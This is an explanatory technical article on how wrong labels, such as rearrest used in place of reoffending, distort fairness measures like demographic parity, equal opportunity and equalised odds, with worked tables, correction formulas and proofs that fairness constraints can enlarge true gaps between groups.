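# How wrong labels distort fairness measures, and when fairness constraints make a classifier less fair

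## Labels, groups and the fairness measures at stake

Courts and prisons in the United States use risk assessment tools, which are statistical models that estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US government, describes the federal prison tool, PATTERN, as a way to assess people's risk of engaging in crime after release. Nobody can observe reoffending directly, because many crimes never reach the police and many that do end without an arrest. Developers therefore generally train these tools to predict rearrest and check their predictions against it. Research on the public data about COMPAS, a commercial tool used in Broward County, Florida, does the same. For example, *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) uses rearrest within two years of release as a stand-in for reoffending, and acknowledges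 that even this choice is debatable.

The substitution matters for fairness because arrest is a better measure of crime for some people than for others. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) points out that two people with the same chance of reoffending can face different chances of rearrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for offenders. A tool may then pass a fairness test on rearrest and fail the same test on reoffending. Parole and probation conditions also affect rearrest more directly than reoffending, according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026).

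Here, reoffending is the *true label*, the outcome one cares about, and rearrest is the *recorded label*, the possibly wrong version in the data. Medicine has the same problem, with illness as the true label and a diagnosis as the recorded one. Developers often respond to disparities between groups by forcing a model to satisfy a fairness measure, which they can usually compute only from recorded labels. Researchers have proved that this can leave the model less fair on the true labels than if the developers had done nothing, but that it can also repair the damage done by wrong labels. Which happens depends on the details of the label errors and the fairness measure.

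### Three measures on one small table

A binary classifier takes a person's features (such as age, prior convictions or test results) and returns a positive or negative answer. It *accepts* a person when the answer is positive. Acceptance is good for the person if the model decides loans, but bad if it predicts reoffending, because the person is then flagged as high-risk. As an example, we will use two groups of 100 people and assume for now that everyone's true label is known.

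| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive (will reoffend) | 40 | 20 |
| Truly positive and accepted | 30 | 15 |
| Truly negative (will not reoffend) | 60 | 80 |
| Truly negative and accepted | 18 | 8 |
| Accepted in all | 48 | 23 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that is positive. It is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of positives that the classifier accepts. It is 75% in both groups (30 out of 40 in group A and 15 out of 20 in group B). The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of negatives that the classifier accepts. It is 30% in group A (18 out of 60) and 10% in group B (8 out of 80).

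*Demographic parity* requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group. If Ŷ is the classifier's answer and G is the group, the condition is P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B). The classifier in the table fails it, accepting 48% of one group and 23% of the other, a gap of 25 percentage points. US employment guidelines use the ratio of the two rates, here 0.48. Under their "four-fifths rule", each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

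Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to demographic parity. First, a firm could satisfy it by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as it hired the same percentage of each group. Second, a perfect classifier violates it whenever base rates differ. In the table, a classifier that accepted exactly the truly positive people would take 40 from group A and 20 from group B. The paper proposed two alternatives that use the true label, Y.

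*Equal opportunity* requires the true positive rate to be the same in each group, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B). *Equalised odds* also requires equal false positive rates. A perfect classifier satisfies both. The classifier in the table satisfies equal opportunity exactly but fails equalised odds, because among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely to receive a high-risk flag as those in group B.

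That last comparison also shows that whom equal opportunity protects depends on which outcome is called positive. Hardt and colleagues treated the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan, as positive, so equal opportunity protects people who deserve a favourable decision. If reoffending is the positive outcome, equal opportunity equalises the treatment of reoffenders and leaves everyone else unprotected. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) instead code "no reoffence" as positive in the COMPAS data. The same wrong record is therefore a missed positive under one coding and a false positive under the other.

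All the figures above come from true labels, so the gaps are *true gaps*. A developer who has only recorded labels computes a *measured gap*, using the recorded label in place of Y. For a finished classifier, the two gaps are equal under demographic parity, which doesn't use Y, but may differ under equal opportunity and equalised odds.

### How labels go wrong

*Label noise* is any difference between recorded and true labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for generic disagreement, and uses "label bias" for systematic errors tied to a particular group, annotator or tool. The broader sense is more convenient here because both the amount and the pattern of the errors matter.

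Two *flip rates* per group describe the simplest patterns of wrong labels. The rate e⁺ is the chance that a truly positive person has a negative record, as when the police never arrest a reoffender. The rate e⁻ is the chance that a truly negative person has a positive record, for instance through a wrongful arrest. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) uses both rates and lets them differ between groups. The main kinds of noise differ in what the flip rates may depend on.

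| Kind of noise | What characterises it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | One rate for everybody | e⁺ = e⁻ = 10% in both groups |
| Class-dependent | The rate depends on the true label | e⁺ = 25%, e⁻ = 10% in both groups |
| Group-dependent | The rate differs between groups | e⁺ = 25% in group A, 5% in group B |
| One-sided | Only one kind of flip occurs | e⁺ = 25%, e⁻ = 0 |
| Feature-dependent | The rate varies with features, even within one group and one true label | e⁺ = 40% in thinly policed districts, 10% elsewhere |

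These kinds of noise can combine. Ceccon and colleagues, for example, study noise that is both one-sided and group-dependent. They turn a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels into negatives and change nothing else. Underdiagnosis of patients with poor access to care would look roughly like this.

Theorists usually assume that e⁺ + e⁻ is less than 1, which means that a truly positive person is more likely to have a positive record than a truly negative person is. If the sum is exactly 1, the record carries no information about the truth. Diochnos (2026) observes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that the condition still lets one of the rates exceed one half. A record that misses most true positives can therefore meet the condition if it contains few false positives.

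Feature-dependent noise is harder to handle because no single flip rate per group describes it. If the police miss a random quarter of reoffenders, the reoffenders in the record still resemble those they missed. If they miss mostly those in certain districts, or those whose crimes are hard to detect, the record holds a skewed sample. Diochnos gives the example of cases near the boundary between the classes, which human experts find hardest to label. Diochnos classifies this kind of noise as "noisy at random", while an older and widely used survey by Frénay and Verleysen calls it "not at random".

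### Flip rates and contamination rates

Flip rates are conditional on the true label, but error rates can also be defined conditional on the recorded label. The *contamination rate* a is the share of a group's recorded positives who are truly negative, and b is the share of its recorded negatives who are truly positive. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) defines its noise rates this way, as the chance that the true label differs from the observed one, given the observed one.

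Contamination depends on the base rate as well as the flip rates, so the two descriptions are not interchangeable. If both groups in the table have the same flip rates, e⁺ = 25% and e⁻ = 10%, their contamination rates still differ. In group A, 10 of the 40 true positives are recorded as negative and 6 of the 60 true negatives are recorded as positive. So 6 of the 36 recorded positives are wrong (a = 17%), as are 10 of the 64 recorded negatives (b = 16%). In group B, 5 of the 20 true positives are recorded as negative and 8 of the 80 true negatives are recorded as positive. So 8 of the 23 recorded positives are wrong (a = 35%), as are 5 of the 77 recorded negatives (b = 6%).

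Writing π for a group's true base rate, the general formulas are

a = e⁻(1 − π) / [e⁻(1 − π) + (1 − e⁺)π]

b = e⁺π / [e⁺π + (1 − e⁻)(1 − π)]

The denominator of a is the recorded base rate. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) derives more general versions that let the flip rates vary with a person's features. For the same flip rates, a is much larger when the outcome is rare. If 40 of 1,000 people are truly positive, the record contains 30 correct positives and 96 false ones, so a is 76%.

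Theptatement "the noise is the same in both groups" is therefore ambiguous, because it can refer to flip rates or to contamination. Equal flip rates imply unequal contamination whenever base rates differ and both kinds of flip occur, so two theorems that each assume equal noise may be making different assumptions. The two quantities also require different data. An auditor can learn the contamination rate a by investigating a sample of recorded positives. To learn the flip rate e⁻, the auditor would have to start with people known to be truly negative, and often nobody knows who they are.

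### How a fairness constraint enters training

Ordinary training looks for the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels. The result is the *unconstrained classifier*. For a *constrained classifier* the developer keeps the same goal and adds a condition:

minimise the error on recorded labels, subject to |measured gap| ≤ δ

The number δ is the *tolerance*, the largest measured gap that the developer allows. Setting it to zero requires exact parity, but in practice developers leave some slack because rates computed from a finite sample vary by chance. The error term always depends on the recorded labels, and under equal opportunity or equalised odds the fairness condition does too.

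*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) provides a widely used algorithm for this problem. The algorithm trains a classifier, checks the measured gap and raises a penalty on whatever part of the condition the classifier violates. It then converts these into penalties for errors on individual training examples and trains again. If the condition is equal opportunity and the measured true positive rate is lower in group B, rejecting a recorded positive from group B carries a larger penalty in the next round, so the new classifier accepts more of them. After many rounds, the algorithm returns a mixture of the classifiers it has trained, from which it picks one at random for each decision. This mixture has close to the lowest possible error among those that meet the condition, where both the error and the condition are measured using the labels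 the algorithm receives.

Changing the training procedure in this way is called *in-processing*. Developers can also intervene earlier or later, as *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026) explains. *Pre-processing* alters the data before ordinary training, for instance by giving more weight to some combinations of group and label. *Post-processing* adjusts the trained model's outputs without changing the model. Hardt and colleagues do this by setting a separate score cutoff for each group, with some randomisation where equalised odds requires it. Post-processing suits models already in service, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) emphasises. It is still vulnerable to label noise, because choosing the cutoffs for equal opportunity or equalised odds also requires labels.

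Separate cutoffs for each group require a *group-aware rule*, which may use a person's group as an input. A *group-blind rule* applies the same decision function to everyone, as the law often requires. The developer may still use group membership during training to compute the gap.

Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, give formulas for the best group-aware and group-blind rules. Both adjust the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, the most accurate one possible given the features, judged on true labels. If both kinds of error count equally, this classifier accepts anyone whose probability of being truly positive exceeds 0.5. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, group A is accepted too often, and violating demographic parity carries a penalty of strength 0.2. The group-aware rule then moves the cutoff to 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group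 B. The group-blind rule does not use group membership, so it shifts the cutoff according to how strongly the features suggest one group or the other. A person whose features point to group A with 90% probability faces a cutoff of 0.58, even if that person belongs to group B.

### Errors in training, in evaluation and in group records

Wrong *training labels* change the model itself. It learns to predict the recorded labels rather than the true ones, and any fairness constraint that relies on labels pushes it towards parity as measured by the recorded labels. To study this error alone, Ceccon and colleagues flip labels in the training and tuning data but leave the test labels unchanged.

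Wrong *evaluation labels* change a model's measured fairness without changing the model. In the first table, the true positive rate is 75% in both groups. If the record misses 5 of the 20 reoffenders in group B, the measured rate for that group depends on which five are missing. If the classifier accepted all five, the measured rate is 10 out of 15, or 67%, and the classifier seems to favour one group. If it rejected all five, the measured rate is 15 out of 15, or 100%, and it seems to favour the other. Its decisions are identical in both cases. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) notes that research on noisy labels has mostly aimed at more robust training. Robust training does not ensure that the reported scores are valid. In real records, errors in training labels and evaluation labels usually occur together, because developers split one flawed dataset into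 a training part and a test part.

*Group records* can also be wrong. Even if every label is correct, the data may place some people in the wrong group, so that the gap compares the wrong sets of people. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, mention survey respondents who conceal their group for fear of discrimination, and patients who leave a question about an existing condition blank. Wrong group records can distort even the measured gap in demographic parity, which wrong labels cannot affect once the classifier is fixed. They can also affect a group-blind rule, because the developer used group records in training.

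## What wrong labels do to each fairness measure

An auditor can use rearrest records to calculate what share of recorded reoffenders a classifier flagged. Equal opportunity concerns the share of actual reoffenders flagged. The two shares can differ, but if the errors in the records are random within each group, a simple formula relates them.

### How measured rates relate to true ones

Take one large group and a finished classifier, and suppose that the chance of a wrong record depends only on a person's true label. A share 1 − a of the group's recorded positives are truly positive. Only chance decided which true positives received a correct record, so these people are a random sample of all the true positives, and the classifier accepts them at its true positive rate. The remaining share, a, are truly negative. They are a random sample of the true negatives, so the classifier accepts them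 at its false positive rate. The measured true positive rate is the weighted average of the two, and the same reasoning works for the recorded negatives:

measured TPR = (1 − a)·TPR + a·FPR

measured FPR = b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR

In group B of the first table, the actual true positive rate is 75% and the actual false positive rate is 10%. With flip rates of e⁺ = 25% and e⁻ = 10%, the contamination rates are a = 35% and b = 6%. This lowers the measured true positive rate to about 52% and raises the measured false positive rate to about 14%.

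Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, state these equations in terms of error rates. Their motivating problem was telling neutrons from gamma rays in a radiation detector, where physicists cannot obtain a pure sample of either. Medical statisticians use equivalent equations to judge a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. They call the true positive rate "sensitivity" and one minus the false positive rate "specificity".

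Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

measured TPR − measured FPR = (1 − a − b)·(TPR − FPR)

Noise therefore brings the two measured rates closer together. In group B, it shrinks the gap between them from 65 points to 38. If the classifier is better than chance and a + b is less than 1, the measured true positive rate is never too high and the measured false positive rate is never too low. Random errors in the record can therefore only make such a classifier look worse within a group, but they can distort fairness comparisons by making it look much worse in one group than in another.

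*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) shows that the same factor applies to the balanced error, which is the average of the false positive rate and the share of positives that the classifier misses. Noise multiplies the distance between this error and 50% by 1 − a − b, so whichever classifier has the lowest balanced error on the recorded labels also has the lowest on the true ones. This helps with choosing a classifier within one group, but not with comparing groups. Each group has its own factor, so two groups with the same true balanced error can have different measured ones.

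### Recovering the true rates

An auditor who knows a and b can solve the two equations for the true rates:

TPR = [(1 − b)·measured TPR − a·measured FPR] / (1 − a − b)

FPR = [(1 − a)·measured FPR − b·measured TPR] / (1 − a − b)

In a medical example from Sherwin (2022), *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, an imperfect reference test classifies 50 patients as ill and 60 as healthy. Judged against that test, a new test appears to have a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%. If the reference test correctly classifies 90% of ill patients and 85% of healthy ones, the new test's corrected sensitivity is 91% and its corrected specificity is 86%.

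The correction depends on accurate error rates. Sherwin repeats the calculation on the same counts, assuming that the reference test detects 75% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. The corrected sensitivity is 85% and the specificity is given as 1.00. Before rounding, however, the formula gives a specificity of 101.5%, which means a false positive rate below zero. Either the assumed error rates are wrong or chance has skewed the counts. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of a tool that reads brain scans for signs of stroke, uses impossible results like this to check its assumptions. It draws 50,000 combinations of plausible error rates for the radiologists' consensus, applies the correction with each and discards any that produce negative counts. The share that remains indicates whether the assumed error rates fit the data.

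Dividing by 1 − a − b also magnifies sampling error. If the factor is 0.44, the correction more than doubles any chance error in the difference between the two rates. The values of a and b cannot generally be determined from the recorded data alone. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Jain, White and Radivojac, 2017) considers data in which some people have a positive label and the rest have none. Its correction to the measured performance requires the share of positives among the unlabelled people and, if some positive labels are wrong, the share of positive labels that are wrong.

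### Gaps that do not exist

A perfect classifier has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, so its measured rates are simply 1 − a and b, and any measured gap comes entirely from the labels. Consider two cases, each with two groups:

| Case | Group | True base rate | Flip rates (e⁺ = e⁻) | Measured TPR | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 50% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
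| 1 | B | 50% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | A | 50% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | B | 20% | 20% | 50% | 6% |

In the first case, only group B's labels contain errors. A fifth of its recorded positives are truly negative. The classifier correctly rejects them, and the auditor counts each rejection as a missed positive. The result is a phantom gap of 20 points in the true positive rate. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) gives a similar example with heavier noise. If 40% of labels are wrong in the larger group and a different share, η, in the smaller one, the Bayes-optimal classifier has measured true positive rates of 60% and 1 − η, and so fails equalised odds on the recorded labels. (The figures hold if that classifier is perfect and half of each group is positive.)

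In the second case, the flip rates are the same for everyone, but the difference in base rates still creates a 30-point gap in the measured true positive rate. Out of 100 people in group B, 20 are truly positive, and 16 of them are recorded as positive. So are 16 of the 80 true negatives. Half of the 32 recorded positives are therefore wrong, and the measured true positive rate is 50%, compared with 80% in group A.

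With ρ for the recorded base rate, the squeeze factor in terms of flip rates is

1 − a − b = (1 − e⁺ − e⁻) · π(1 − π) / [ρ(1 − ρ)]

The first part is 0.6 in both groups. The second is 1 in group A but 0.74 in group B, which lowers group B's factor to 0.44.

The classifier in the first table is imperfect but shows the same effect. It accepts 75% of the actual positives in each group. With flip rates of 25% and 10% in both groups, the measured rates are about 67% in group A and 52% in group B. An auditor would report an equal opportunity violation of about 15 points where none exists.

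In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested how much random errors in test labels matter on real datasets. They kept trained models fixed, treated the existing labels as true and flipped up to 30% of them. Their main measure was calibration error, the mismatch between predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. In an income prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed this error by at least 20%. Across the datasets, the relative change was larger for the smallest group than for the largest.

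Adebayo and colleagues attribute the difference to group size, since a few wrong labels affect a small group's results more. That explains why results for small groups vary more from one random draw to the next. But flipping the same share of labels does not, on average, change a group's true or false positive rate more just because the group is small. Unequal base rates could also contribute to the difference. So could a lower initial calibration error in the small groups, because the results are percentage changes, and the same absolute increase is a larger percentage of a smaller starting error.

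### Gaps that disappear

Noise can also conceal a real gap. Suppose again that 20% of all labels are wrong, with true base rates of 50% in group A and 20% in group B. This time the auditor finds a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, so the classifier appears to satisfy equalised odds exactly. The inverse formulas give different true rates:

| | Group A | Group B |
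|---|---|---|
| Measured TPR | 50% | 50% |
| True TPR | 60% | 84% |
| Measured FPR | 20% | 20% |
| True FPR | 10% | 16% |

The classifier finds 84% of the actual positives in group B and only 60% in group A. A larger share of group B's recorded positives are mislabeled, which lowers its measured true positive rate to the same level as group A's. Equal measured rates would guarantee equal true rates if a and b were the same in both groups, but equal flip rates ensure this only when the base rates are also equal.

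Wang and colleagues construct an example in which only one group has wrong labels. Group A has 200 actual positives, and all its labels are correct. Group B has 300 actual positives and 300 actual negatives, and a quarter of each have the wrong label. The classifier accepts 100 of the positives in group A, and in group B it accepts 200 of the positives and none of the negatives. Its true positive rates are therefore 50% for group A and 67% for group B. On the recorded labels, group B's rate is three quarters of 67%, or 50%, the same as group A's.

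The general formula in the same paper does not fit this example. Wang and colleagues express the true rate as a mixture of the measured ones, with flip rates as the weights:

TPR = (1 − e⁺)·measured TPR + e⁺·measured FPR

To derive it, they assume that once the recorded label is known, the true label provides no further information about the classifier's answer. Their reason is that the classifier learned only from recorded labels. The assumption holds when a model that has memorised its training records is tested on those same records. For new people, the classifier relies on their features, which are informative about the true label regardless of the recorded one. For a perfect classifier in a group that is half positive, with 20% of labels flipped, the measured true and false positive rates are 80% and 20%, and the formula returns a true positive rate of 68% instead of 100%. The formula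 also implies that equal flip rates preserve equalised odds, which the table above contradicts. This matters for the proofs of harm that rest on the formula.

Both kinds of distortion can occur in the same dataset. In image segmentation, a model marks which pixels belong to an object, and its score is the overlap between the marked region and the labelled one. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* compares the gap in this score on corrupted and true labels, using the CelebA dataset of faces. At a corruption level of 50%, the measured gap was 11.4 points and the true gap 5.5, so the corrupted labels exaggerated the disparity. At 75%, they understated it, because the measured gap had fallen slightly to 10.0 points while the true gap had risen to 17.0. The model itself also got worse as its training labels did.

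### When only one kind of error occurs

If the record misses some true positives but contains no false ones, then a is zero and the first equation reduces to measured TPR = TPR. The recorded positives are a smaller but still representative sample of the true positives. The recorded negatives include some true positives, so the measured false positive rate is too high. For example, when a tool correctly flags a reoffender whom the police never catch, the flag appears to be a false positive.

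Suppose the police miss a random 25% of reoffenders in both groups of the first table. The measured true positive rate stays at 75% in each group, but the measured false positive rate is 36% instead of 30% in group A, and 14% instead of 10% in group B. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) derive this result in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*. They also show that the measured positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who truly reoffend, equals the true value multiplied by 1 − e⁺. A tool whose flags are equally reliable in both groups will therefore seem less reliable in the group whose reoffenders more often escape arrest.

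When the only label errors are false positives (b is zero), by contrast, the measured false positive rate is exact and the measured true positive rate is too low. If 10% of the true negatives in the first table are recorded as positive and every true positive is recorded correctly, the measured true positive rates are 69% in group A and 56% in group B. The following table assumes that label errors are random within each group and true label, and that the classifier is better than chance.

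| Measure | Missed positives only | False positives only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| Equal opportunity (TPR) | Exact | Distorted | Distorted |
| Equal FPR | Distorted | Exact | Distorted |
| Equalised odds | Distorted | Distorted | Distorted |

Equalised odds does badly because it compares both true positive rates and false positive rates, and each kind of label error distorts one of them. If missed arrests are the only errors, they don't distort equal opportunity when reoffending is the positive outcome, but they do when "no reoffence" is.

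The same pattern holds for classifiers trained under a fairness constraint. Liao and Naghizadeh (2022), in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, model a firm that accepts people who score above a cutoff, which can differ between groups. Suppose an earlier decision maker wrongly marked some qualified members of the disadvantaged group as unqualified, regardless of their scores. A rule that equalises true positive rates on those records also equalises them when measured against people's actual qualifications, but the same is not true of false positive rates. If the decision maker instead marked some unqualified members of the advantaged group as qualified, equal false positive rates still hold for actual qualifications, but equal true positive rates generally do not. Demographic parity still holds under either kind of error.

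### Demographic parity and base rates

Demographic parity does not use labels, so wrong labels cannot distort the gap measured for a trained classifier. But a classifier trained on wrong labels may accept the wrong people or too few people.

Suppose a quarter of the truly positive members of group B are recorded as negative and all other labels are correct. A member of group B with a 60% probability of being truly positive then has a 45% probability of a positive record. A group-aware classifier that predicts the record as accurately as possible rejects this person but accepts someone in group A with the same true probability. The effective cutoff for group B is a true probability of 67% instead of 50%. Part of the resulting acceptance gap comes from the wrong labels. An auditor can measure the gap correctly but can't tell from the gap alone how large that part is.

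Forcing the gap to zero does not undo this. In Liao and Naghizadeh's model, mislabeling qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified raises the cutoffs for both groups under demographic parity. Acceptance rates remain equal, but the firm accepts fewer people from each group than it would with correct labels. Although wrong labels do not affect the measurement of demographic parity in a finished classifier, a small amount of noise in training moves the disadvantaged group's cutoff more under demographic parity than under equal opportunity if qualified people are rare enough in that group. However, in a lending simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), constraints other than demographic parity failed because they relied on the biased record, which suggests an advantage to a measure that uses no labels.

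Labels matter again when someone asks whether an acceptance gap is justified. A perfect classifier fails demographic parity when base rates differ, so it is natural to compare the acceptance gap with the gap in base rates. The available base rates, however, are calculated from recorded labels. Fogliato and colleagues describe a popular reading of the COMPAS results that follows similar reasoning, in which unequal error rates are a harmless by-product of unequal rearrest rates, but rearrest rates are themselves distorted.

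In the first table, flip rates of 25% and 10% turn true base rates of 40% and 20% into recorded rates of 36% and 23%. When both groups have the same flip rates, the difference between their base rates always shrinks, here from 20 percentage points to 13. When the flip rates differ between groups, they can create a difference where none exists. If 40% of each group reoffends and the police miss a quarter of the reoffenders in one group only, the recorded rates are 40% and 30%. Drug offences in the United States may be an example. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it.

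An auditor who knows the flip rates can recover the true base rate as (recorded rate − e⁻) / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻). If the flip rates are unknown, a match between acceptance rates and recorded base rates is weak evidence of fairness, since a classifier trained on the recorded labels tends to reproduce their base rates.

### Errors that depend on features

All of these formulas assume that people with a wrong record resemble others in their group with the same true label. Feature-dependent noise violates this assumption. If the police mostly miss reoffenders with short criminal histories, and the classifier gives such people low scores, then it is more likely to flag the reoffenders in the record than those the police missed. Its measured true positive rate will be too high, even though no one is wrongly recorded as reoffending.

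*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example of how large the effect can be. One patient in five has typhoid, and the reference test misses half of them but gives no false positives. The new test detects 80% of the ill patients. If the two tests make their errors independently, comparing them gives the correct sensitivity of 80% but a specificity of 82.2% instead of the true 90%. This is the missed-positives case again, and the inverse formula recovers the true specificity. If instead the two tests tend to detect the same ill patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test detects 64% of the ill patients the reference test missed and 96% of those it found, so its apparent sensitivity rises to 96%.

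Correlated errors are a particular danger when the labels come from a model similar to the one under test. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*

A 2025 study describes auditing against flawed labels as using a "biased ruler", and found systematic bias in the machine-generated tumour outlines it examined. *False Confidence* (2026), which concerns neck scans, describes two ways such labels mislead. They can inflate the gap between groups if their biases are unrelated to the model's own errors. Labels that nearly copy the model's output shrink the gap, but also remove much of the random variation in the scores, so a small difference becomes statistically significant.

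Fogliato and colleagues show that when the only labeling errors are reoffenders recorded as not reoffending, the measured true positive rate is too low only if the tool is more likely to flag the missed reoffenders than the recorded ones. They consider this unlikely in practice. An auditor can't tell from the recorded data which group the tool is more likely to flag, and without further assumptions can only calculate bounds on the true rates.

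## Proofs that a fairness constraint can make a classifier less fair

Label noise can make a fair classifier look unfair. In an audit, this produces a misleading report. But if the developer trains the classifier to close the measured gap, the algorithm has to change correct decisions, and those changes can create a true gap. A small example is enough to prove this.

### A perfect classifier that fails the test

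A lender has 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. Half of each group is qualified, meaning truly positive. The features determine exactly who is qualified, by the same rule for both groups. All of group A's labels are correct, but 20% of group B's are wrong. Ten of group B's 50 qualified members are labeled negative, and ten of its 50 unqualified members are labeled positive.

Unconstrained training still produces a perfect classifier despite the wrong records. In group B, 80% of the people whose features mark them as qualified have positive records, so the rule that best fits the records accepts them all. For the same reason, it rejects everyone whose features mark them as unqualified. Its decisions differ from the records in 20 cases, and in all 20 the record is wrong. The classifier's true gaps are zero, but it accepts only 40 of group B's 50 recorded positives, so its measured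 true positive rate is 100% in group A and 80% in group B.

Now suppose the lender demands equal opportunity with zero tolerance and allows a group-aware rule. A fifth of group B's recorded positives are truly unqualified, so the mixing formula from the previous section turns the constraint into

TPR(A) = 0.8·TPR(B) + 0.2·FPR(B)

where all the rates are true ones. For the perfect rule, the left side is 100% and the right side is 80%. TPR(B) is already at its maximum, which leaves two ways to close the gap:

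- Lower TPR(A) to 80% by rejecting ten qualified members of group A. This adds ten errors on the recorded labels.
- Raise FPR(B) to 100% by accepting all 50 unqualified members of group B. Forty of them have negative records and ten have positive ones, so this adds 40 errors and removes ten.

The algorithm minimizes errors against the recorded labels, so it rejects the ten people in group A. Mixing the two options doesn't produce fewer errors, because each adds errors in proportion to its use. The measured gap falls from 20 points to zero, and the true gap rises from zero to 20. The features don't show that the ten rejected people are less qualified than the other 40, so the rule has to choose them at random or by some irrelevant detail.

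The choice between the two options depends on the groups' relative sizes. If group B had fewer than a third as many members as group A, the lender would lose less by accepting everyone in group B. The true positive rate would then be 100% in both groups, so equal opportunity would hold on the true labels, but the lender would also be accepting every unqualified applicant in group B.

Equalised odds adds a second equation:

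FPR(A) = 0.2·TPR(B) + 0.8·FPR(B)

Subtracting it from the first gives TPR(A) − FPR(A) = 0.6·[TPR(B) − FPR(B)]. Recorded errors in both groups fall as these differences grow, so keeping the rule for group B perfect is the best choice, whatever the groups' sizes. Group A then gets a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Because of the wrong labels in group B, the lender rejects ten qualified members of group A and accepts ten unqualified ones, the same numbers as the wrong labels.

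| Constraint on a group-aware rule | TPR, A | FPR, A | TPR, B | FPR, B | Measured TPR gap | True TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 20 points | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 20 points | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 80% | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 20 points |
| Equalised odds | 80% | 20% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 20 points |

Demographic parity does no harm here because the perfect rule already accepts half of each group. A looser tolerance reduces the harm from the other two constraints. Under equal opportunity with a tolerance of 5 points, the lender rejects 15% of group A's qualified members instead of 20%. The constraint would permit the perfect rule only if the tolerance were at least 20 points, the size of the phantom gap, and a developer who allowed that much would also miss many real gaps.

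One argument for accepting such losses is that a constraint can hold both groups to a lower level of performance and so give the decision maker a reason to collect better data or labels, as Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) observe in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*. In the example, the lender loses ten good customers until it fixes group B's records. But the incentive works only if the lender realises the records are at fault, and it cannot tell that from the measured gap, which is now zero.

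### One rule for everyone

Because the groups are identical, a group-blind rule has the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in both, and its true gap is always zero. Its measured gap is

TPR − (0.8·TPR + 0.2·FPR) = 0.2·(TPR − FPR)

With zero tolerance, the two rates must be equal. The rule then accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, which is no better than choosing people at random.

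This is Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues, who prove it for any amount of symmetric noise in one of two identical groups. They do not say that the classifier must be group-blind, but the proof requires this because it assumes that the true rates are the same in both groups. The theorem does not apply to a group-aware rule. In the table above, such a rule still distinguishes qualified from unqualified people in group A under either constraint, though less well under equalised odds.

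The theorem's conclusion does not require symmetric noise. If a share *a* of group B's recorded positives are wrong, the measured gap is *a*·(TPR − FPR), so any false positives in the record have the same effect. If the record only misses true positives, *a* is zero and the constraint does no harm to a group-blind rule in this setting. A lender could therefore enforce equal opportunity safely if its old files wrongly mark some good customers in group B as defaulters, but not if they wrongly mark some defaulters as good customers.

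A small tolerance helps less than one might expect. If the lender allows a measured gap of 2 points, then 0.2·(TPR − FPR) can be at most 0.02, so the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most 10 points. With half of each group qualified, accuracy is

½ + ½·(TPR − FPR)

which is at most 55%. A tolerance of 5 points raises the limit to 62.5%. The lender can reach 55% by accepting a tenth of the qualified applicants and nobody else, or by accepting all of the qualified applicants and nine tenths of the others. Both rules make the same number of errors on the record, so the training objective gives no reason to prefer either.

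A group-blind rule thus loses the same amount of accuracy for both groups, and its true gap stays at zero. Only the group-aware rule becomes less fair, in the sense that its true gap grows. Wang and colleagues also tested a group-blind rule on census data, where the groups are not identical, and found that accuracy fell for both.

### Parity on the record only

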